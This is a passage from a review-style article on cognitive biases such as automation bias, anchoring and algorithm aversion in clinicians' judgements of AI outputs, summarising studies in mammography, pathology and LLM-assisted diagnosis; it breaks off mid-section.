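# Cognitive bias in clinicians' judgements of AI outputs

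## What is a biased judgement of an AI output?

Clinicians increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) software that interprets patients' data, and they must decide how much weight to give each result. Their judgement is biased when they predictably give a result more or less weight than its accuracy justifies. Researchers began to study such errors in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and others later applied the ideas to medical software and then to AI.

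A radiologist who reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, gives it a BI-RADS category from a standard scale that helps doctors choose what to do next. Category 2 means a benign finding, and category 4 means a suspicious one that usually calls for a biopsy. Suppose she leans towards 4 for a patient who has cancer, but the software displays 2, so she enters 2. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested wrong categories like this on 27 radiologists, and even the very experienced ones did much worse when the displayed category was wrong. The software could also lay a heat map over the image to mark the areas behind its result, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

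An AI output is whatever the system shows the clinician, such as a category or a heat map. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives other examples: a flag for lung cancer on a chest image, a warning that a patient is at risk of sepsis, and a drafted message to a patient. Risk tools often give a probability. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, answer in fluent prose and can write out a whole diagnosis with reasons. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) contrasts all of these with older instruments. A laboratory analyser gives a potassium level that the clinician must interpret, whereas an AI output is already an interpretation.

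Clinicians may find AI advice hardest to doubt when it is written as prose. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent written recommendation gives readers less reason to think of an alternative, which makes them more likely to accept it uncritically. *Black Box Warning* gives an example of the possible harm, in which a doctor follows an LLM's advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. Sánchez regards the special persuasiveness of fluent text as plausible but untested.

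### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that saves effort and usually works but fails in predictable ways. One example is "This software is nearly always right, so it is probably right now." *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes cognitive biases as the systematic errors that arise from such shortcuts. It traces this idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974.

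Automation bias is giving too much weight to an automated output and too little to contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. Someone who acts on a wrong output makes a commission error, as the radiologist did when she entered category 2. Someone who misses a problem because the AI did not flag it makes an omission error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment on omission errors in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI output wrongly indicated no cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at the spot where the cancer was.

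Automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that has mostly been reliable, overlaps with this. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people catch the fewest errors when they are also handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

Anchoring is adjusting too little from the first estimate or suggestion one has seen. Tversky and Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number pulls later estimates towards it. Suppose a pathologist would have put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 60%, sees an AI estimate of 30%, and settles on 45%. That movement alone does not prove a bias because, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational. It becomes a problem when the pathologist moves just as far towards an estimate that plainly conflicts with the slide.

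Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits what one already believes. AHRQ warns that a clinician who suspects a diagnosis before seeing the AI output may check the output less thoroughly if it agrees with her. The same bias could lead her to dismiss a correct output that contradicts her diagnosis.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) uses the term both for a tendency to distrust a system's recommendations and for a rapid loss of confidence after the system errs, sharper than if a human adviser had made the same mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, includes studies in which clinicians' trust fell steeply after they saw errors, even though the tool was still performing within its expected range.

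Automation bias and confirmation bias are hard to tell apart in practice. The radiologist who entered category 2 may have stopped looking once the software displayed a result (automation bias), or she may have been half hoping for a benign finding and taken the result as proof (confirmation bias). Her entry in the record is the same either way, so researchers need extra evidence, such as a first answer given before the AI output appears or a recording of eye movements, to tell which occurred.

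### Bias and ordinary mistakes

A bias shifts clinicians' answers in a consistent direction across many cases, either towards the AI output, even where it is wrong, or, with aversion, away from it. Radiologists also misread mammograms without any software, because they are tired, the image is poor or the cancer looks like normal tissue, and these mistakes would happen whatever the AI output was. One wrong decision therefore cannot establish a bias. Researchers have to compare answers to the same cases with and without the AI output, or with a right output and a wrong one.

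A clinician can also make an error by following AI advice without having judged badly. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and the clinician has no better information, following it is reasonable, even though about five patients in 100 will get a wrong answer. Whether the judgement was good depends on how much weight the output deserved at the time, and the clinician needs some idea of how often the tool is right to estimate that.

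Three figures describe how accurate an AI tool is. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool marks as having it. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool marks as free of it. Positive predictive value is the share of positive outputs that are correct.

A tool can have high specificity and still have a low positive predictive value. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, in which radiologists working with AI reached a specificity of 98.5%. In the trial's interim analysis, they recalled about 22 of every 1,000 women for further tests and found cancer in about 6, so nearly three in four recalls were false alarms. Healthy women so greatly outnumber women with cancer that even a small error rate among them produces most of the positives. These figures are for radiologists and software together, but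 the same arithmetic applies to an AI flag on its own, so a clinician who doubts a positive flag for a rare disease may be reasoning well. The figures can also change when a clinic's patients differ from the people the developers tested the model on.

### Four outcomes

If the AI can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or overrule it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrules the AI |
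| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: the clinician rejects a correct output |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: a commission error, or an omission error if the AI missed the problem | The clinician catches the AI's error |

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, that is, staying in the top-left and bottom-right cells. (On a scale with several steps, such as BI-RADS, the bottom-right cell does not guarantee a good result: a radiologist can reject a wrong category and pick another wrong one.)

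The table leaves out what the clinician thought before seeing the AI output. If the radiologist had already settled on category 2 before the software displayed 2, we can't tell from her answer whether she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore sets out a stricter scheme, which counts only cases where the first human answer and the AI advice differ and one of them is right. Switching from a right answer to wrong advice counts as over-reliance, while keeping a wrong answer despite right advice counts as relying too much on oneself. To use the scheme, an experimenter has to collect an answer before the AI output appears.

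Trust is different from biased judgement. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires, from reliance, a behaviour they can observe. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly without checking whether its advice is sound.

An invented example shows why neither high nor low trust in an AI is good in itself. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans and gets 90 right. Dr A overrules only the ten wrong answers, so all 100 of her decisions are correct. Dr B also overrules ten answers but cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. On average, he rejects nine right answers and one wrong one, which leaves him with 82 correct decisions. Drs A and B followed the AI equally often and might well give the same answers on a trust questionnaire,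 but Dr A made 18 more correct decisions. Dr C accepts every answer and gets 90 right, eight more than Dr B.

Most of the evidence behind this way of measuring reliance comes from people who are not doctors. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. The distinctions also apply in medicine, but doctors' error rates may differ from those in the studies.

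### From the cockpit to the clinic

The terms "commission error" and "omission error" come from aviation. As airliners became more automated, psychologists noticed that automation prevented some human errors but allowed new ones. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed, and described automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of watchfully seeking information. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had made a related distinction between misuse of automation, which includes relying on it too much, and disuse, which means neglecting it.

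The clearest early demonstration is Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. In it, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

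Two other results from that experiment are still relevant to medicine. First, the students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it, so the aid helped overall even though it caused errors they would rarely have made alone. Second, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They over-relied on it anyway, which suggests that too much trust doesn't fully explain over-reliance. In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this literature and linked both complacency and automation bias to people withdrawing attention from what the machine seems to be handling.

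*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011; in print 2012), a systematic review, brought the subject into medicine. It covered decision support systems, software that advises people on a decision. In healthcare, these included programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) or suggested diagnoses. Of 13,821 papers, the reviewers kept 74, which came from aviation, healthcare and other fields.

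*Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, a doctoral thesis by Goddard (2012), includes the review as a chapter and gives the numbers in full. Four healthcare studies, three on ECGs and one on drug orders, had compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with clinicians who judged the same material without it. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). With wrong advice, 231 of 427 decisions were wrong, compared with 172 of 407 without any advice. The cases were hard, and most of the errors in the advised group would probably have happened anyway. Only the excess, about 12 decisions in every 100, can count as the effect of the advice.

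Goddard considered the "negative consultation", in which a clinician has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches, an even clearer measure. In four studies this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The benefit was again larger than the harm. In one of these studies, clinicians switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. In Goddard's own experiment on prescribing, advice raised accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%, although prescribers abandoned a correct choice in 5.2% of cases.

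The search for the review ended in January 2010, before today's image-reading networks and language models, and few of the healthcare studies stated how accurate their software was. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information, and they cite evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They are more careful than the early literature about the size of the bias, which appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people feel accountable for the decision. They also note that there is little long-term research.

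They see people's preference for saving effort as a major cause of bias. In one randomised experiment they describe, 2,784 people worked on data an AI had already labelled, and they corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes. The participants were not treating patients, but the finding about effort fits a worry AHRQ raises about clinics. Hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce their staff's workload, and clinicians may get that relief by checking the outputs less carefully.

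## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

In experiments, clinicians given wrong AI advice answer incorrectly in about a third to four-fifths of cases. The share depends on the task and the clinicians' experience. It also depends on how researchers count, because some clinicians would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### Mammograms with a wrong category

The highest rates come from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms, every one shown with a BI-RADS category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

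When the AI suggested the right category, radiologists at every level of experience entered the correct one about 80% of the time. For the 12 mammograms where it suggested a wrong category, inexperienced radiologists were correct in 19.8% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 24.8% and very experienced ones in 45.5%. According to RSNA, the very experienced group had only five members, with more than 15 years of experience on average, while the other groups had 11 members each.

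The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. In a clinic, that mistake could send healthy women for further tests and biopsies. Radiologists also showed some under-reliance, entering a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggested one was correct.

Sánchez accepts the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it does in routine screening. The AI was simulated, its 12 errors in 40 cases were far more than systems in clinical use make, and the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients. The experiment also had no condition in which the radiologists read mammograms without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misread on their own.

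### When AI help does more harm than good

A tool that misleads radiologists when it is wrong can still be worth using if it is right often enough. The figures from the mammography experiment give a rough estimate of how often it must be right, if we assume a level of accuracy for the radiologists working alone.

If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly without AI, a correct category from the AI raises their accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, to 79.7%, and a wrong one lowers it by 50.2 points, to 19.8%. One wrong category cancels the benefit of about five correct ones, so the AI lowers their overall accuracy if it is wrong in more than about 16% of cases.

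The same calculation works for any group. Let R be the radiologists' accuracy when the AI is right, W their accuracy when it is wrong, and U their accuracy without it. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, their overall accuracy with it is (1 − e)R + eW. This equals U when

e = (R − U) / (R − W)

and any higher error rate makes the radiologists worse off than they would be alone.

| Experience | Break-even AI error rate if unaided accuracy is 65% | If it is 70% | If it is 75% |
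| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| Moderately experienced | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| Very experienced | 47% | 33% | 20% |

The answer depends heavily on the assumed unaided accuracy, which should not be the same for everyone because very experienced radiologists probably do better alone. If they would get 75% right and the inexperienced 65%, the break-even rates are 20% and 25%. Wrong advice does less damage to experienced radiologists' accuracy, but right advice also has less room to improve it.

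In the experiment, the AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases. At that rate, overall accuracy comes to about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. If all three groups would have scored 70% alone, the first two would have been more accurate without the AI.

These estimates assume that the AI errs on mammograms of average difficulty. If it errs mostly on hard ones, and the inexperienced radiologists would get only 50% of those right on their own, a wrong category lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points instead of 50, and their break-even rate rises from 16% to 24%. If the AI seldom errs, the break-even rate might fall, because radiologists may check it less and so lose more accuracy each time it errs. The formula also treats every wrong category as equally bad, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an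 unnecessary biopsy.

Sánchez reviews the full results of the Swedish MASAI trial, which took place in a real screening programme. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Some of those radiologists may well have followed wrong AI outputs, but not often enough to cancel the gain in detection.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Reading a category off a screen is a narrow task. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors also follow an LLM's mistakes when they work out a whole diagnosis, in a randomised trial called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. (With no untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the training helped.)

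Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional sources. Half of the doctors received the chatbot's original recommendations, which contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

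Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group given error-free advice and 76.1% in the other group.

The effect on the three cases that contained errors was larger than the 14-point average. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

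The 14-point difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice in one group with the benefit from right advice in the other, because the control group also had ChatGPT, and its advice was correct. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the doctors who received planted errors did better or worse than they would have without ChatGPT. If they would have scored 75% on their own, having the chatbot left them slightly worse off. If they would have scored only 60%, they gained from it overall, since half of its advice was still good.

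*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial of doctors in Pakistan with LLM training, does compare AI with no AI. Among the 58 doctors who completed it, those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Scores from the two trials are not directly comparable because the participants, and possibly the cases, differed. Still, the low score without an LLM makes it plausible that much of the gap Qazi and colleagues found arose because one group missed out on help. Their trial is better read as a measure of how strongly doctors' accuracy depends on the accuracy of the AI they consult.

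### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection to results like these, which is that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. If a misleading referral letter or a confident but mistaken colleague would have led the doctors astray just as easily, the results reflect how people use advice in general rather than anything specific to AI.

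Testing the objection requires giving doctors the same wrong advice under different labels, which Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already done in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in them. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the study presented them half the time as the output of an AI system and half the time as the opinion of an experienced radiologist. Every participant received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

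Wrong advice reduced accuracy sharply in both groups of doctors. The label made no significant difference to their diagnoses, and wrong advice was not significantly more harmful when it appeared to come from AI. This supports the objection and means that the term "automation bias" may overstate the machine's role in the effect, at least for a single suggestion shown beside an image.

The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, yet they followed it just as much. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a vignette study in which most participants were nurses, found a similar mismatch. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying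 images relied little on AI advice of any kind. Specialists who can check the answer themselves may be harder to mislead, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove this.

Gaube and colleagues also classified individual doctors as susceptible if they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. This was true of 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors, but each doctor received wrong advice only twice. Another 28% of the radiologists got both of those cases right and the remaining 44% got one right, so the radiologists were wrong about half the time after wrong advice. If each radiologist had a 50% chance of error on each case, a quarter would be expected to get both wrong and a quarter to get both right, which is close to the actual results. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently easy to mislead and others consistently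 critical.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, however, used only correct advice and found that doctors made more accurate diagnoses when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. So the source can matter in some circumstances. The paper suggests that participants in the earlier study may have been less generous towards the AI because they had seen it make mistakes.

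Even if AI and colleagues can mislead doctors equally easily, AI advice may reach them differently. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software may present its answer before the doctor has reviewed the case, and may do so on every case with no discussion. A doctor who sees a wrong answer before forming an opinion may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Zwaan and colleagues' objection is a good reason not to blame AI for a general human tendency, but that tendency could still cause more errors where AI supplies more of the advice.

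### Errors clinicians would have made anyway

Some of the wrong diagnoses in the study by Gaube and colleagues would have occurred without the advice, but the study had no group without advice to show how many. The mammography experiment has the same weakness. A recent trial in simulated primary care shows how much this matters.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, recruited 13 family doctors in Madrid. Each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by an LLM. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses in real time. In the other 120, the assistant still listened and produced suggestions, but nobody saw them.

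The hidden suggestions provide a baseline for how often doctors agree with a wrong suggestion they haven't seen. In the unassisted consultations, the hidden suggestion was wrong 47 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 19 times (40.4%). In the assisted consultations, the assistant's main suggestion was wrong 51 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 29 times (56.9%). The 56.9% figure alone is therefore not evidence of severe over-reliance, because doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the advice.

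Doctors and AI often make the same mistakes because they work from the same misleading evidence. Suppose a patient with a blood clot in the lung has symptoms that look like anxiety. The doctor and the AI may well both diagnose anxiety without either influencing the other. The researchers chose difficult cases, which probably made these shared mistakes more common.

The two percentages differ by about 17 points, which is the estimated effect of seeing the wrong suggestion. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in errors to a very large increase. The trial had only about 50 relevant consultations in each group, too few to settle whether there is an effect, and the non-significant result (P = .09) does not show that there is none. The estimate is roughly similar to Goddard's 12 extra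 wrong decisions per 100.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. In an exploratory analysis, the gains were largest in the hardest cases, but in the easiest quarter of cases doctors did about eight points better without the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

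In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven with it, so the false marks added 12 readings to the 11 that had already aroused some suspicion. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 unremarkable ratings to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

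Some studies still skip this subtraction. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, doctors in specialist training, on breast images. It counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This count includes residents who would have chosen the same wrong category without the AI, so the resulting rate is an upper limit on the AI's influence.

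### Counting changes of mind

Comparing each clinician's answers before and after they see the AI output isolates its influence more directly. Raees and Papangelis report that this two-stage method has become standard in recent studies of reliance.

The simplest measures of reliance are the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI, and the switch fraction, which is the share in which they change their first answer after seeing its advice. Both are of limited use because they don't account for whether the AI was right. Dr A and Dr B in the earlier example would have the same agreement fraction. For numerical estimates, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the distance between that figure and their first estimate. The pathologist in the earlier example, who moved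 halfway towards the AI's estimate, gave it a weight of one half. This measure also doesn't show whether the change made the estimate more accurate.

Schemmer and colleagues, on whose work *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* draws, devised a pair of ratios that do take correctness into account. Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which a person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / (right answers kept + right answers abandoned)

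Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected / (wrong answers corrected + wrong answers kept)

A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score zero on the first and 100% on the second.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) applies these ratios to 46 doctors who answered medical questions with an LLM's help. When the doctors were right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time and abandoned it about 35% of the time. When they were wrong and the LLM was right, they accepted the correction 64.3% of the time. Their overall accuracy nevertheless rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted wrong answers far more often when the LLM gave no supporting citation (92% of the time) than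 when it gave one (35%).

In the two-stage method, people who have just committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than they would in a clinic where they see the AI output first. Comparing clinicians who see the advice with clinicians who never do, as in the Madrid trial, avoids this problem but cannot show which individual decisions the AI changed.

### Doctors' notes in real clinics

All of these experiments used simulated patients or images that nobody was going to act on. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of over-reliance among doctors treating actual patients. The randomised trial involved 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, two-thirds of the participants talked to a chatbot called PreA, which asked about their symptoms and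 wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The other third did not use it.

The researchers tested whether the specialists were simply taking over the chatbot's assessments. They trained a computer program on a sample of the specialists' notes to tell which patients had used PreA. If the specialists had been copying from the reports, their notes should have had recognisable features. The program's F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often its positive answers are correct, was 0.57. Because roughly two-thirds of the notes came from patients who had used the chatbot, tossing a coin for each note would give about the same score. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the LLM's content.

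The result is reassuring about copying, but the trial had made copying difficult. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report and read it on the patient's own phone, which the researchers chose to stop them from pasting text into their notes. Hospitals that build an LLM into their record software would remove that obstacle.

A doctor can also adopt a chatbot's diagnosis without copying its words. If a specialist wrote "gastritis" because the chatbot had suggested it, the note might look much like any other note about gastritis. The researchers separately compared how many diagnoses, tests and treatments the specialists recorded, but replacing a right diagnosis with a wrong one doesn't change the count. The chatbot probably influenced the specialists' thinking somewhat, since 72 of the 111 found it useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among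 its most valuable features.

In a later comparison, reviewers found that the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in 66.7% of cases and disagreed outright in less than 6%. The other notes were blank, so when a specialist recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's more than 90% of the time. The chatbot may usually have been right, or the specialists may have followed it even when it was wrong. To find out, researchers would have to establish each patient's correct diagnosis and check whether specialists who saw a wrong report made the same mistake more often than specialists who saw none.

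## Which mental shortcuts cause the errors?

A clinician who follows a wrong AI output may have shifted their estimate too far towards a displayed number, stopped looking too early, interpreted an unclear finding to match the output, or mistaken fluent writing for accurate writing. Researchers need experiments that change one thing at a time to tell these causes apart. They know most about how far clinicians shift towards a number and least about how fluent writing affects them.

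### Anchoring on a number

Researchers often describe advice taking as a weighted average:

final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × own first estimate

Here w is the weight of advice introduced earlier, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, close to the true 18%, and an AI then displays 36%. If w, the weight she gives the AI's figure, is 0.44, her final estimate is 0.44 × 36 + 0.56 × 20, or about 27%. Direct DNA sequencing requires about 25% tumour cells, so she now accepts a sample she would have rejected on her first estimate, and the test may miss a mutation because the sample contains too little tumour DNA. With a w of 0.3, her final estimate would have been 24.8%, and she would have correctly rejected the sample.

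The best size for w depends on how accurate the pathologist and the AI are. If their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

best w = V(own) / (V(own) + V(AI))

where V is the variance of each one's errors. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is twice the pathologist's, its variance is four times as large and the best weight is only 0.2. A w of 0.44 is therefore about right for a good AI and far too high for a poor one.

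Rosbach and colleagues estimated these weights for 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images but substantially wrong on the others. With its help, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

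The experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 in their final estimates and their own earlier figure a weight of 0.55. The weight on the AI's figure was 0.30 when it was further from the truth than the expert's earlier figure, and 0.74 when it was closer. The experts seem to have partly discounted poor advice.

These weights probably overstate the anchoring, because pathologists' estimates vary from one reading to the next. If an expert first estimates 40% for a slide that is really 60% tumour, a second estimate will probably be higher, and so closer to an accurate AI's, even if the expert never sees the AI's figure. The experiment had no second reading without AI, so nobody can subtract this effect.

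Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert started on the correct side of the 25% threshold and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard found for such switches. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 include many estimates for which the AI was right. However, some of the 38 estimates might have crossed the threshold on a second look even without the AI.

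The experts followed the AI from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct one only 29 times. By this count, switching did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell. An AI can bring most estimates closer to the truth and still push some estimates near a threshold to the wrong side.

### Time pressure

Half of the images in the pathology experiment came with a ten-second countdown. Time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent. The 38 harmful switches were split evenly between images with and without the countdown, but the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it.

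The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. The weight they gave it rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This change is too small to explain the larger errors by itself. Even when the expert and the AI were 40 points apart, an extra weight of 0.07 would move the final estimate by less than three points. Each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so much of the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

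AHRQ describes automation bias as a particular risk under time pressure or a high workload. In the earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people short of time relied on automation more in some experiments and less in others. A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure of a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

### Searching less

People can rarely check every part of a complex scene, and they remember poorly where they have already looked, as Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) explain in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. They have to decide when to stop looking, and an AI output can give them a reason to stop. Radiologists had a similar problem before AI. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, noticing one abnormality in an image can make them less likely to notice others.

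Eye tracking provides the most direct evidence. In the mammography experiment that AuntMinnie describes, readers caught far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them. The readers worked for the UK's national breast screening programme, and *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives their median experience as 14 years. A fixation is a moment when the gaze rests on one place. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI, and the fixations were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56.

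AuntMinnieEurope's opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* seems to go too far in concluding that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". The two gaze measures fell by about 6% and 4%, while the share of cancers the readers caught fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

Radiologists can look at less of an image and still get better results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds on the lesions instead of 4.4. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They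 spent their time where the AI had found something suspicious, which works well as long as the AI marks the right places.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite pattern on chest X-rays. Three radiologists looked for lung nodules, with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. When a box correctly marked a nodule, they took about five seconds longer and covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs than they did without the box. However, all three read the X-rays with boxes first, so practice may have made the second reading, without boxes, quicker.

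In the session with boxes, twelve X-rays had a nodule but no box. One radiologist found only two of these nodules in that session, compared with eight in the session without boxes, while the other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. The main gaze analysis leaves out cases where the boxes were wrong, but on the correctly marked X-rays, the radiologist who missed so many was also the fastest and typically covered 53% of the lungs, compared with 74% and 86% for the others. One person's results cannot establish a cause, but they are what we would expect if someone stopped searching when no box appeared.

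AHRQ warns that a plausible AI diagnosis may make clinicians less likely to consider rarer ones. It calls this difficulty in thinking beyond the most obvious solution "functional fixedness."

### Reading findings to fit the output

A clinician can look at an unclear finding and interpret it to match the AI output. Researchers can separate this from reduced searching by describing the findings in words, so that clinicians don't have to locate them in an image.

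In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast cases, each with a written description of the imaging findings and an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of two sets of cases, so each resident saw only one version of each case.

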